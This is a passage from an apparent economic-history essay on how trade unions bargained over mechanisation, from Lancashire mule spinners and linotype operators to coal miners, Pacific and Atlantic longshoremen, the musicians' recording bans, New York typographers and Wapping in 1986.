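| Linotype | 4 | Almost all of it | Grew, partly because of the machine | Many for a few years, mostly older men for good |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | Up to 4 | Some | Grew for other reasons | Few before 1905 |
| Stone-planer | 8 | Uncertain | Did not grow | About half the trade, with other new tools |
| Owens machine | 18 | None | Grew for other reasons | More than half the trade by 1917 |

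The value of the old skill to an employer depended on machine costs and wages as well as on the work itself. Suppose a machine costs $6 a day to own and run, a skilled operator earns $4 and an unskilled one earns $2. The employer pays $10 a day with the skilled operator and $8 with the unskilled one, so the skilled operator is worth hiring if he produces 25 percent more. If the machine cost nothing, he would have to produce twice as much. Expensive machines can therefore favour skilled operators, provided that the operator controls the output, which the attendant of an Owens bottle machine did not.

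Barnett thought displacement depended more on how many workers a machine replaced and how quickly it spread through the trade than on how useful the old skill remained. He reasoned that a machine can save almost any amount of labour, while demand and workers' ability to change jobs usually respond within narrower limits. His cases cannot really settle the ranking, because the two machines that saved the most labour also made the least use of the old skill, and either factor could explain the heavy displacement.

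### The mule spinners share the gains

Lancashire cotton spinners kept their position on the self-acting mule, a machine that employers had hoped would make them replaceable. A mule drew out and twisted cotton on a moving carriage. Hand mules needed a strong, skilled man to control the carriage, but the self-acting mule, which the engineer Richard Roberts developed between 1825 and 1830, controlled it mechanically. Lazonick (1979), in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change*, argues that the spinner survived largely because he also recruited and supervised the assistants who mended broken threads. Employers found it convenient to leave that job with him, and his union later defended the arrangement. Barnett's idea of retained skill therefore has to include managing people as well as operating the machine.

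From the 1870s, detailed piecework lists governed spinners' pay. The Oldham list split the gain from running a mule above a standard speed roughly equally between the firm and the spinner. If a faster mule cut the time needed to spin a pound of yarn by 10 percent, the piece rate, and so the firm's labour cost per pound, fell by about 5 percent. The spinner's hourly earnings rose by about 5.6 percent (0.95 / 0.90 = 1.056).

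Faster machines could raise spinners' wages, which gave their union a reason to want them. In a January 1892 diary entry quoted by Webb and Webb, the secretary of the spinners' union in Bolton wrote that he and a firm at Hindley would look for ways to speed up its mules "so as to give better wages". At another mill he obtained an extra 2s. 6d. a week for men on three pairs of mules until the firm had repaired and altered them. Such payments made it more expensive for firms to keep poor machinery.

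The piece-rate lists needed constant policing. A firm could cut a spinner's earnings without changing the list by buying cheap cotton, because the thread broke more often and he had to keep stopping the mule. Employers whose machines were improving quickly complained that piecework gave workers part of the benefit of higher speeds.

### The engineers lose control of machine tools

British engineers made a claim much like the printers'. As new machine tools took over work that skilled men had done by hand, the Amalgamated Society of Engineers wanted its members to run them at the skilled rate. Employers wanted to put lower-paid workers on the simpler machines and pay them by the piece. The union refused all new piecework until 1892, even for long runs of identical parts, and Webb and Webb report that as a result "establishment after establishment became closed to the union". The ironfounders'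 union kept refusing piecework and lost automatic casting to a separate class of workers whom its rules barred from membership.

In July 1897 the union pressed London firms for an eight-hour day. The employers' national federation responded with a lockout that spread across the country and lasted until January 1898. Control of the machines soon became at least as important an issue as hours. Under the settlement the union dropped the eight-hour demand, and employers gained full discretion over who worked their machine tools and on what conditions. They could also hire non-union workers, introduce piecework and take on as many apprentices as they liked.

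Employers wanted this freedom because they faced stronger American and German competition, and because a skilled man's full training was wasted on a machine that repeated one operation. But they used their new rights only gradually. According to figures from the union's historian, James Jefferys, about 60 percent of workers in the federation's firms still counted as skilled in 1914, falling to about a third by 1933. Many firms made varied goods in small batches, for which skilled men remained useful.

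### Five union policies

In *The Impact of Collective Bargaining on Management* (1960), Slichter, Healy and Livernash sorted American unions' responses to new technology into five policies: willing acceptance, opposition, competition, encouragement, and adjustment with an effort to control how the technology was used. They thought a union's choice depended on the type of union, the economic state of the industry, the nature of the change and how far it had already gone.

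The stonecutters opposed machines with bans, and the blowers competed with them by accepting lower wages. The Bolton spinners encouraged faster mules, and the printers chose adjustment and control. Willing acceptance does not describe any of these unions well, perhaps because a craft union has more to lose from a machine than an industrial union does. A union could also follow more than one policy at a time. In 1909 the blowers were trying to compete with the Owens machine both by cutting their prices and by encouraging semi-automatic machines.

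The categories are less useful for predicting results. The printers and the engineers both tried to reserve new machines for skilled members at skilled rates, but only the printers succeeded. Compositors' knowledge made them better linotype operators, whereas many machine tools required only part of an engineer's knowledge. The printers also negotiated mostly with individual newspapers, which feared a boycott, while the engineers faced a national employers' federation that could afford to shut its members' works for six months.

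Timing also seems to have mattered. The printers claimed the right to run the linotype before employers had trained anyone else to use it. The stonecutters made the same claim to the planer seven years after it began to spread, and by then they were asking employers to dismiss experienced operators and hire more expensive men who had never run the machine.

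## Mines and docks: machinery accepted for money and security, 1945–1972

John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers of America from 1920 to 1960, did not seriously try to keep machines out of coal mines or slow their adoption. Since the 1920s he had argued that the soft-coal industry had too many mines and too many miners, and that competition among them kept everyone poor. If the union could impose one high wage everywhere, the worst mines would close and the rest would have to mechanise. Fewer people would work in coal, but they would earn a decent living. As an industrial union, the United Mine Workers would also represent whoever ran the machines.

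By the late 1940s Lewis had another reason to welcome machinery. Railways were switching to diesel and households to oil and gas, so coal had to be cheap to keep its remaining customers, mainly power stations and steelworks.

### Coal: fewer miners at a higher wage

After months of strikes and short working weeks, the union and the main mine operators settled in March 1950. The basic wage rose by 70 cents to $14.75 a day. The operators also raised their payment to the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents for every ton mined, and to 40 cents in 1952. The fund dated from 1946, when the federal government seized the mines during a strike and agreed to a payment of 5 cents a ton. Lewis did not ask for limits on machines or on how fast operators adopted them, though the 1950 contract did not formally exchange machinery for money. The union called few national strikes over the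 next two decades.

Unlike a payment per hour, a payment per ton does not shrink when a machine replaces a miner. In 1950 the average miner produced 6.8 tons a day, which brought the fund about $2 at 30 cents a ton. In 1960 he produced 12.8 tons a day, which brought in about $5 at 40 cents a ton.

| Year | Soft coal mined (million tons) | Miners employed | Tons per miner per day |
|---|---|---|---|
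| 1950 | 516 | 415,600 | 6.8 |
| 1960 | 416 | 169,400 | 12.8 |
| 1969 | 561 | 124,500 | 19.9 |

According to federal mine statistics, the coal industry lost 246,000 jobs, or 59 percent, during the 1950s. Output fell by a fifth, which would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs if output per miner had stayed the same. Most of the loss therefore came from higher output per miner, although if coal had not become cheaper, the industry would probably have sold less and lost some of those jobs anyway.

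The miners who stayed did well, with the basic wage reaching about $24 a day in 1959. Operators could afford this because labour cost per ton fell slightly, from roughly $2.50 in 1950 to $2.30 in 1960, calculated as the daily wage divided by daily output, plus the royalty.

The miners who lost their jobs got very little. The contract provided neither severance pay nor retraining, and employment fell by almost 9 percent a year in the 1950s, too fast for retirements and resignations to absorb. Many families left for the factory towns of Ohio and Michigan, and West Virginia's population fell by 7 percent in ten years. Others stayed in the coalfields without work or took jobs at small non-union mines.

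The fund could not make up for this. It had paid pensions of $100 a month, built ten hospitals in Appalachia, and brought decent medical care to places that had never had it. But its income depended on how much coal union mines sold, while the number of people with a claim on it kept growing. In 1954 the trustees stopped cash payments to disabled miners and widows. In 1960 they withdrew medical cards from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and in 1961 they cut the pension to $75. They then gave up the hospitals. The union caused some of the trouble itself. In 1971 a federal judge found that the trustees had left large sums in a bank the union controlled, where the money earned no interest.

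### What the Pacific longshoremen had to sell

Ten years after the coal settlement, the dockworkers of California, Oregon and Washington made a more explicit bargain. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, negotiated with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association. Stan Weir, a longshoreman who had lost his place on the San Francisco docks in 1963, compared Bridges's contract with Lewis's in *B Men and Automation* (1967) and condemned both for their human costs. He was close to the events but hardly neutral.

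The longshoremen had unusual control over their work. After a long strike in 1934, they won hiring halls where elected union dispatchers shared out the jobs. Companies could not keep favourite crews, and nobody depended on a foreman's goodwill for work. Another essay by Weir, *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* (2012), calls the next 27 years the most successful experiment in workers' control the United States had seen.

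The union also accumulated rules that made more work. A sling could lift no more than 2,100 pounds. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to touch the dock and move to another pallet before it could go aboard. Gangs had eight men in the ship's hold when many jobs needed four or fewer. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes the resulting "four-on, four-off" system, in which half of the men played cards while the others worked. Employers complained that these practices gave the Pacific ports the highest dock costs in the country.

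Union leaders could see that the work rules would not last. Handling sugar in bulk instead of bags had already cut the work of unloading a ship from 6,650 hours to 1,000, according to the Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. Trucks and railways were also taking coastal freight from ships. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, adds that the union feared government intervention if it resisted for too long. In 1957 the union informally decided to let employers buy out the rules, which it described as the men's property rights.

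The two sides first made a temporary deal. In August 1959 the employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund over the next year and to keep the registered workforce at its 1958 level, except for attrition. The union let them bring in labour-saving machinery but not reduce the gangs.

They still had to agree on how to calculate the men's share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) recounts that employers had talked since the early 1950s of sharing the gains from mechanisation. In May 1960 they offered instead to pay for a free hand, with a wage guarantee if work declined. The union accepted the idea, and the two sides then argued over exactly what the employers were buying and for how much.

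With a fixed price, neither side had to measure productivity, which was difficult. The association kept elaborate records from 1960 to 1963 and then abandoned them because it could not separate the effects of new methods from changes in the kinds of cargo. The Lancashire spinners' piece-rate lists had avoided this problem because a mule's speed is easy to observe. But if the savings exceeded expectations, the employers rather than the longshoremen would keep the difference until the contract expired.

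### The agreement of 18 October 1960

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to operate efficiently, change working methods and use labour-saving devices, and they no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". Cargo could go straight from truck to ship on its original pallet. The basic gang for general cargo shrank to four men in the hold, plus two who attached the slings, a winch driver, a hatch tender and, in some ports, a gang boss. If the men had to move cargo by hand, the employer added two more men for unloading or four for loading.

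The union kept the extra men for cargo that men still carried piece by piece, and it kept the 2,100-pound load limit where the method and the number of men were the same as when the limit was set. Weir therefore overstates the case in claiming that the union gave up its manning scales and load limit even for this cargo. But an employer could escape the limit by adding men or a machine, which counted as a change of operation. Longshoremen soon called the heavier slings "Bridges loads".

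When an employer introduced a new method, it had to discuss the number of workers with the union. If they disagreed, the employer could set the number itself at once, and the union could take the dispute through the grievance procedure to an arbitrator. The men had to keep working in the meantime unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. The longshoremen therefore accepted the change first and argued about it afterwards, which was almost the reverse of the veto that the railroad telegraphers were demanding in the same years.

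The union kept a ban on "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload for the individual worker. Higher output from better organisation, new machines or the end of old restrictions did not count as speed-up.

In return the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, which came to $29 million with the $1.5 million already accumulated. About $3 million a year was for retirement, disability and death benefits. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or receive it in monthly instalments from age 62. The remaining $2 million a year was for the pay guarantee, which the parties set at 35 hours a week.

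The guarantee had several limits. It covered only longshoremen and clerks who were fully registered when the parties signed, and their number would fall through attrition. It applied when new methods reduced the available work but not when trade declined, so the men carried the risk of a recession themselves. If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion, so the employers could not owe more than the agreed amount.

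The employers also protected themselves against strikes. If any local branch stopped work in breach of the agreement or defied an arbitrator, the employers could permanently withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual payment. A walkout in one port could therefore reduce a fund shared by longshoremen in every port.

### What the employers saved

Employers soon benefited from the deal. According to Keesling, the economist Paul Hartman estimated that output per hour was about 20 percent above its 1960 level by 1963 and about 32 percent above it by 1964. Hartman thought the end of restrictive rules contributed most to the increase. Containers were still rare in these early years, so employers saved mostly by using fewer men for the same kind of work.

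Keesling's own table, from the association's records, gives somewhat lower figures, and it allows a rough estimate of the savings in money. In 1965 longshoremen worked 24.4 million hours and moved 30.8 percent more cargo per hour than in 1960. At the old productivity the same cargo would have taken another 7.5 million hours:

24.4 million × 0.308 = 7.5 million hours, and 7.5 million × $5.31 an hour = $40 million.

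Repeating this calculation for the whole contract, from January 1961 to June 1966, gives about $130 million, more than four times the $29 million fund. Hartman's higher productivity figures would add about $14 million for 1963 and 1964. Other estimates are of the same order. Max Kossoris, writing in the government's *Monthly Labor Review* in 1966, put the employers' net gain at $120 million, while Carlsson gives total savings of about $200 million without giving a source.

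This calculation does not show that the men received less than a quarter of the gain. It leaves out what employers spent on machines, although it also leaves out the value of getting ships back to sea sooner. More importantly, the cost of an hour's labour rose by 43 percent between 1960 and 1966. Higher productivity paid for the higher wages, so the labour cost of handling a ton of cargo barely changed, from $4.94 in 1960 to $5.02 in 1966. Employers benefited by avoiding a steep increase in costs. The labour cost per ton fell substantially only after 1967, to $3.46 in 1970.

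The union had sold employers the right to use labour-saving devices without getting a promise that they would use them to make the work lighter. Some employers put off buying machines because they could load the slings more heavily instead, and by 1963 Bridges was demanding that they mechanise faster. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) quotes the historian Marc Levinson's account, in which the union filed grievances about the lack of machinery and, after arbitration, employers had to provide more forklifts and winches in June 1965.

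### Who was left out

The longshoremen approved the agreement by about two to one. Many of the opponents were younger men, who called it an "old man's contract". A 35-year-old gave up the same protections as a 60-year-old but would wait decades for a retirement bonus. Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco longshoreman and well-known writer, objected on behalf of future workers. He believed the present generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that an earlier one had handed on.

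The fund excluded several groups who were already on the docks. In 1959 the union and the employers had created a class of partly registered "B men". They had regular work and paid dues, but they could not vote, and they chose jobs after the fully registered "A men", which usually left them the heavy work in the hold. Casual workers came after them. Weir estimates that A men from before 1960 moved little more than half of the cargo that paid for the bonuses. B men, casuals and members who joined after 1960 moved the rest and got no share.

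B men also made the guarantee cheaper to provide, because they and the casuals lost hours first when work was short, which kept the A men's hours up. The B men had little means of protesting. In 1963 the union and employers jointly expelled 82 of them in San Francisco, including Weir. Weir says the hearings were secret, the men did not learn the charges, and more than 80 percent of those expelled were Black.

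Weir also reports that accidents rose by 20 percent in the first year of the agreement, citing a San Francisco branch bulletin, and that they fell slightly on the East Coast. One year is weak evidence, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971) likewise found that men who handled sacks thought their work had become harder and that containers had brought new dangers.

### The renewal of 1966

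Work increased, although the parties had prepared for it to fall. Growing Pacific trade and shipments to the war in Vietnam raised longshoremen's hours from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. The average A man's week never fell below 35 hours, and the guarantee never paid out. By the time the contract expired, almost $13 million had built up.

The union asked to drop the guarantee and share out the money, which came to $1,223 for each eligible man. In the new five-year contract, employers promised $34.5 million, mostly for a retirement bonus of $13,000. To discourage men from waiting for a better offer, the bonus fell by $83.33 for each month a qualified man stayed on, up to $3,000. Employers gained more freedom over manning and the right to move skilled men between jobs.

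The employers also gained a clause, 9.43, that let companies employ skilled men steadily instead of calling them from the hiring hall each day. Employers complained that the hall often failed to send enough qualified operators, and a company with an expensive crane wanted someone who knew the machine. For the union, steady employment threatened the principle that members shared work equally, and it revived the old fear of favouritism. Union officials assured members that the clause would affect only a few men in each port.

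This time 42 percent of the A men voted against the contract. It lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle but passed because of San Francisco, where retired members could vote.

Dropping the guarantee turned out to be badly timed. Containers carried about half a million tons through the Pacific ports in 1960 and 8.7 million in 1970. According to the Oakland Museum, a ship took 11,088 hours of longshore work before containers and about 850 afterwards. Total longshore hours stayed above 24 million until 1969 and then fell by 19 percent in one year.

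Union leaders admitted that they had underestimated the container. They had also failed to foresee that the remaining manual work, packing small shipments into containers and unpacking them, could move to warehouses a few miles inland, where workers often belonged to another union, the Teamsters. In 1969 the association agreed that ILWU members would do this work at stations on or near the docks.

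### The strike of 1971–72

When the second contract expired on 1 July 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* (1974), the main disputes were over the union's demands for control over container packing, a new guarantee of a full week's work or pay, and higher wages. The two sides also disagreed about the steady men. By then many crane operators were going straight to work without passing through the hall, and badges reading "No 9.43" had spread from San Francisco to the other ports. Striking branches ordered the steady men back to the hall.

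A court injunction stopped the strike in October. While the strike was suspended, work in Los Angeles and Long Beach largely halted in a dispute over whether companies or the hiring hall should choose among about 300 steady men. The strike resumed on 17 January 1972 and ended in February, after a total of 134 days on strike. The association estimated that longshoremen lost $45 million in wages and benefits in the first 100 days, more than the employers had promised the fund for the previous five years.

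The settlement restored a guarantee for A men, at 36 hours a week, and gave B men one for the first time, at 18 hours. The employers' liability was $5.2 million a year. They also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that anyone outside the ILWU packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, to help fund the guarantee. Clause 9.43 stayed in the contract, but an arbitrator ruled in July that a company could use a steady man for no more than 22 days a month.

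Outsiders then undid part of the settlement. The federal Pay Board, which was trying to control inflation, cut the first-year wage increase from 72 cents an hour to 42. Freight companies that employed Teamsters complained to the labour board, and in May a federal judge ruled that the container tax and the rule reserving the work near the ports for ILWU members were illegal. A month later another ruling went against the older version of the container clause. The employers had accepted these terms, but they had no right to assign work that belonged to other firms and another union.

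Fully registered men did well in the following years. The 1973 contract barred cuts to the registered workforce except through attrition or mutual agreement. Hours worked fell to 12 million in 1977, half the 1960 figure, and output per hour rose to more than five times its 1960 level. Lincoln Fairley, who had been the union's research director, wrote in 1979 that nobody had been laid off. Average earnings for fully registered men rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, well ahead of prices.

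The union relied on jurisdiction as well as money in later contracts. The ILWU and Pacific Maritime Association's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2002) assigns to longshoremen all machinery "now or hereafter" used to move cargo, with some exceptions. The contract still contains a pay guarantee and rules for steady men, and it was in force when disputes over automated terminals began.

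### The Atlantic ports guarantee an income

On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association, a separate union, resisted changes in manning for longer. New York gangs had 20 men. When employers demanded smaller gangs in 1962, the union refused to discuss anything else until they withdrew the demand, and a strike shut every port from Maine to Texas. A presidential board ended the strike by postponing the question of gang size while the Department of Labor studied it.

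Stowe directed the study and describes it in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*. His investigators found that New York employers were wasting labour, but that gang size was only part of the cause. Most loading needed only two of the eight men on the dock. At many piers four of the other six could move to the hold, leaving two idle, while at piers with stricter rules all six stood idle. A checker hired to record a single automobile received eight hours' pay and could not check anything else.

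The study recommended dealing with job security and wasted labour together, and after another strike the New York parties did so in early 1965. The union agreed to reduce gangs by three men in stages, to let employers reassign specialised workers, and to eliminate 250 checkers' jobs by attrition. The employers guaranteed every man in the basic workforce 1,600 hours' pay a year, about 31 hours a week. The New York employers could offer this because the port had spent a decade removing casual workers from its register. Employment had fallen from 51,282 in 1951–52 to 27,134 in 1961–62, before containers mattered much. Such a guarantee would have made no sense in Charleston or Galveston, where more than half the workforce worked fewer than 100 hours a year.

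The Atlantic union also won a royalty on containers, which employers had paid since around 1960. From 1969 the contract required longshoremen to unpack and repack many mixed-load containers that other workers had filled within 50 miles of the port. Critics called this pure make-work, while the union said it was keeping a job that its members had always done at the pier. Unlike the Pacific rules of 1972, the Atlantic rules eventually survived in court, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1985. Levinson notes that the guarantee was still in effect as late as 2005, with a tax on containers financing payments to New York longshoremen whom the technology had supposedly displaced.

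The Pacific approach is often credited with better results. Fairley's figures show that the number of registered longshoremen fell by 10 percent on the Pacific coast between 1960 and 1970 and by 35 percent on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. This gap overstates the Pacific agreement's effect, because trade with Asia was booming and the eastern ports had begun with far more surplus labour. Its clearer success was avoiding a major strike for eleven years after 1960, while nearly every contract renewal in the east led to a strike.

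### Bargaining with every employer at once

Lewis and Bridges each negotiated with an association that represented most of an industry. This prevented the undercutting that had defeated the Nottingham framework knitters and the Chicago stonecutters, whose agreements bound only some employers. A dock company that paid into a retirement fund alone would have lost business to companies that did not, but when the whole coast paid, its competitors had the same expense. The association could also pool the cost among its members, and longshoremen could transfer from declining ports to busy ones.

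It also helped that the union could bind its own branches to the deal. Under the 1960 agreement, a coast arbitrator could overrule any local branch, and the threat to withhold fund payments gave the branches a reason to restrain one another. An employer needs this assurance before it buys expensive equipment, because workers could later use a strike to demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up. On the Atlantic coast, by contrast, every other port had to wait for New York to settle wages. Local grievances went unresolved for years, and Stowe thought this structure made strikes almost inevitable. He suggested bargaining for the whole coast at once.

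Centralised bargaining hurt workers and firms with little influence over it. Los Angeles longshoremen resisted the first agreement alone, and Weir recounts that employers beat them by diverting ships to other Californian ports, with the support of senior union officials. Small dock companies complained that the agreement was too expensive for firms that could not afford much machinery. In coal, small operators accused the union and the large companies of setting wages high enough to drive them out of business. Lewis had recommended a similar policy in the 1920s. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a union could lose its protection from antitrust law if it agreed with one group of employers to impose a wage on the others.

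Longshoremen fared much better than miners under mechanisation, and industry-wide bargaining does not explain the difference. Coal jobs disappeared at almost 9 percent a year during the 1950s. The number of A and B longshoremen fell from 14,490 at the start of 1960 to 12,277 at the start of 1971, or 1.5 percent a year, which ordinary retirements could easily cover. Trade through the docks was growing while demand for coal was shrinking. The longshoremen also controlled who could join the workforce, and from 1959 they had a promise that it would shrink only by attrition. Lewis had secured a high wage for those still mining but left the number of miners to the operators and the market.

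## Musicians and typesetters against recordings and computers, 1942–1986

Musicians could stop orchestral records from being made, because nobody could make one without them. Longshoremen had no such power over machines, which they could refuse to work with but could not stop anyone from building. James Petrillo, who became president of the American Federation of Musicians in 1940, complained that the iceman had not created the refrigerator, but a musician who played for a recording was creating "the machine which destroys him". *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) reprints his remarks.

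### The recording ban of 1942–44

Sound film had already put thousands of theatre musicians out of work. The union spent more than $1 million on newspaper advertisements asking people to choose theatres with live orchestras, but not one theatre took its orchestra back, according to the union's own journal, International Musician (1948). Radio stations then began to fill their airtime with records. According to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), performers had no copyright in their recordings. In 1940 a court ruled that a station could broadcast any record it had bought. The union could not use the law to stop the stations, so it turned to the record companies.

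A ban would fail if good players stayed outside the union. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, describes how Petrillo first brought the solo instrumentalists into the union and then kept the Boston Symphony, the leading non-union orchestra, off radio and records until it joined too. The British musicians' union helped by blocking exports of records to America.

Members stopped recording on 1 August 1942, though they could still play live on the radio and make records for the armed forces. In a Gallup poll, 73 percent of the public wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo. The Justice Department sued under antitrust law and lost, because the courts regarded the ban as a labour dispute. When the National War Labor Board took up the case, the union's lawyers argued that the ban was not a labour dispute.

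In February 1943 the union proposed that record companies pay a fee on every record into a fund to employ out-of-work musicians. The companies objected that they would be paying for people they had never employed. They had a point, since Petrillo's main target was radio, and he did not expect them to provide many more jobs.

The companies could wait because they had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press anyway. But Decca had a smaller stockpile and signed in September 1943. Most of the others followed, except Columbia and RCA Victor. In June 1944 the War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work while the two sides negotiated payments, but Petrillo refused. In October he also turned down a request from President Roosevelt. By then shellac supplies had recovered, Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and the violinist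 Jascha Heifetz had left RCA Victor to record for Decca. The last two companies signed in November, more than 27 months after the ban began. By settling first, Decca had taken business from the other companies until they settled too, whereas at Nottingham in 1811, hosiers who ignored the agreed prices had ruined the settlement.

### What the musicians' fund achieved

About 600 companies eventually signed the contracts. The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 record (0.7 to 2.5 percent of the price). Companies that leased recorded music to radio stations paid 3 percent of their revenue. These were the first major contracts of the period under which American employers paid a union directly, and critics feared that the idea would spread, particularly after John L. Lewis won his coal fund in 1946. The musicians replied that a record, unlike a ton of coal,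 could be used many times and replace a player each time.

The fee did not reflect this difference, because it depended on how many records people bought, not on how often anyone played them. If a radio station played a 35-cent record a hundred times, the fund still received a quarter of a cent. Stations bought about 1 percent of all phonograph records, and jukebox operators another 19 percent. Most of the money therefore came from records for the home, which the union had never opposed. In return for the fund, the union gave up its demand that stations stop broadcasting ordinary records.

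The fund collected about $4.5 million by the end of 1947 and paid for nearly 19,000 free performances in schools, veterans' hospitals and other places, at roughly $240 each. The union was so large that the first allocation gave most local branches only $10.43 per member, about a quarter of the $41.25 each player then earned for a three-hour recording session. Some members complained that branches gave the work to favourites who already had jobs.

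Musicians who made records lost 27 months of recording income, and the royalties went to the fund rather than to them. In 2016 the magazine of the New York branch published two opposing views of the strike within a few months. Mars called it "an overwhelming success", while Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) called it "a war against all recording musicians".

In 1947 Congress made it a crime for employers to pay into a fund that a union alone controlled. Petrillo banned recording again in January 1948. This time the large companies had stockpiled enough music for several years, but in December they agreed to continue the royalty under an independent trustee, who could also hire musicians from outside the union. According to Hits Daily Double's *MPTF Turns 75*, the new fund has distributed about $620 million since 1948, or roughly $8 million a year. Its activity has fallen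 from 11,000 performances in 2004, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*, to just over 2,000 in 2018–19, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund's *Our Mission*. The royalty has survived several changes of format. Under the American Federation of Musicians' *SRLA Signatory Packet* (2026), record labels pay a small share of their sales and streaming revenue into several funds.

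Neither ban brought live music back to the radio. In 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed American stations employed musicians all year, and those stations had 2,450 staff players in total. The broadcasters' association claimed in NAB Reports (1948) that new technology had given musicians more work than before, and that there was no unemployment among them. Mars thinks the first ban hastened the decline of the big bands, because singers could go on recording while the bands could not. Wartime travel restrictions probably hurt the bands as well.

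### New York's typographers

New York's newspaper compositors held back the machines that could replace them for much longer. Their predecessors had claimed the work of operating the linotype in the 1890s, when it still needed a printer's skill. After 1945, two new techniques threatened to make that skill unnecessary. In teletypesetting, a punched paper tape drove the linotype automatically. By 1951 news agencies were selling their stories on tape, so a paper could print them without its own compositors setting them. Phototypesetting replaced metal type with photographic images, and computers later made it far more efficient.

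*Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) follows Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as Big Six, through 26 years of bargaining over these techniques. At first the union refused to let publishers use a new process until they agreed to have union members operate it. By the mid-1950s newspapers elsewhere in America had about 3,000 teletypesetter units, but New York's dailies had none in their composing rooms.

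The publishers conceded the jurisdiction clause in 1955, and the union then demanded rules that made the equipment hardly worth buying. Under a 1961 agreement, a paper had to train twice as many operators as it needed. Training lasted 70 weeks and cost $2,000 per trainee, on top of full wages. A paper that needed ten operators would have paid 1,400 weeks' wages and $40,000 in training costs. By 1962 only papers that could reuse the tape for editions they printed in other cities had found the system worthwhile.

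The strike of 1962–63 was about more than automation. Sherman (2012) recounts in *The Long Goodbye* that Bertram Powers, president of Big Six, wanted a large pay rise, a 35-hour week, and contracts that expired on the same day for all ten newspaper unions. The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, had been settling first and setting the pattern for the other unions. The publishers wanted to set stock-market tables from agency tape. They also complained that they spent $1.2 million a year having printers reset type that had arrived ready-made from outside shops.

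On 8 December 1962 Powers struck four papers that he thought could afford it. Other publishers shut their papers in solidarity, and the city went without its seven main dailies for 114 days. The printers could hold out because typographers across the country voted by almost three to one to give 3 percent of their earnings to the strike fund. The settlement let publishers use outside tape for only two-thirds of the material they had wanted to set with it, and they agreed in principle to pay into an automation fund.

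In 1965 Big Six won a veto over new automated equipment. Publishers also agreed to pay the union's fund all their direct savings from using outside tape. This left them almost no reason to automate, whereas Lancashire mill owners had kept about half the gain from faster mules. The union backed its demands with "chapel meetings", workplace union meetings that stopped production. These meetings took up 15 hours of each working day at the *Daily News* in 1967 and 17 hours at the *New York Times* in 1970.

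Four of the seven dailies disappeared soon after the strike. The *Mirror* closed in 1963. The *Herald Tribune*, the *Journal-American* and the *World-Telegram & Sun* merged in 1966, and the merged paper closed the next year. Sherman thinks the strike helped put them out of business, but the *Mirror* was already losing money, and radio and television were taking advertising from all of them. Powers had considered two of the four sound enough to strike. The link with automation is clearer at a smaller paper, the *Long Island Star-Journal*, which warned that it would close unless it could automate. The union refused and went on strike in March 1968, and the paper never reopened.

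### Jobs for life, 1974

By 1974 the *Daily News* had trained people from outside the union to run phototypesetting machines. When Big Six slowed production that spring, managers used the machines to set the paper. Powers destroyed a printing plate in the confrontation that followed, and the police arrested him. The printers walked out, but the other unions crossed their picket line and the paper kept publishing. Big Six settled after 16 days.

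The publishers gained complete freedom to automate their composing rooms. In return, every regular employee and substitute who stayed received a job for life, even if the two sides never signed another contract. Printers who retired early could collect up to $15,000, and pensions improved. The *Times* agreed to nearly the same terms.

The guarantee probably cost publishers less than it sounds. Most of the printers who walked out in 1962 were in their forties, so by 1974 many were within about ten years of retirement. Publishers could expect the surplus of printers to shrink steadily, and they no longer had to share the savings with a union fund.

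Hochwald's *Cold Type* (1988) describes a visit to the composing room of the *Times* in July 1978, the last month it used linotypes. The printers had taken an eight-week course on the new equipment from people they scornfully called "typists". There were already too many printers for the work, and Hochwald found that petty squabbles had replaced the old camaraderie. The *Times* had employed 1,200 union printers in 1960. Bolshevik Tendency's *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), a hostile left-wing account that seems to date from the late 1980s, puts the number by then at barely 300, a fall of about 5 percent a year, which is close to what ordinary attrition would produce. The same account reports that the national union shrank from 103,000 active members in 1960 to fewer than 50,000. The union disbanded in 1986, and its remaining branches joined the Communications Workers of America.

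### Wapping, 1986

Print unions in London had also kept computers from replacing compositors on the national newspapers. The owners of *The Times* stopped publishing it for almost a year in 1978–79 to try to introduce new technology. They failed, and in 1981 they sold the paper to Rupert Murdoch, whose company, News International, already published the *Sun* and the *News of the World*. The company built a printing plant at Wapping in east London and secretly installed a computer system there, on which journalists could typeset their own articles. The electricians' union helped the company recruit staff.

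News International wanted a legally binding contract that ruled out strikes, ended compulsory union membership and gave managers full control over staffing. About 5,500 print workers went on strike on 24 January 1986. The company dismissed them and produced its papers at Wapping that weekend. British law at the time allowed an employer to dismiss an entire striking workforce without redundancy pay.

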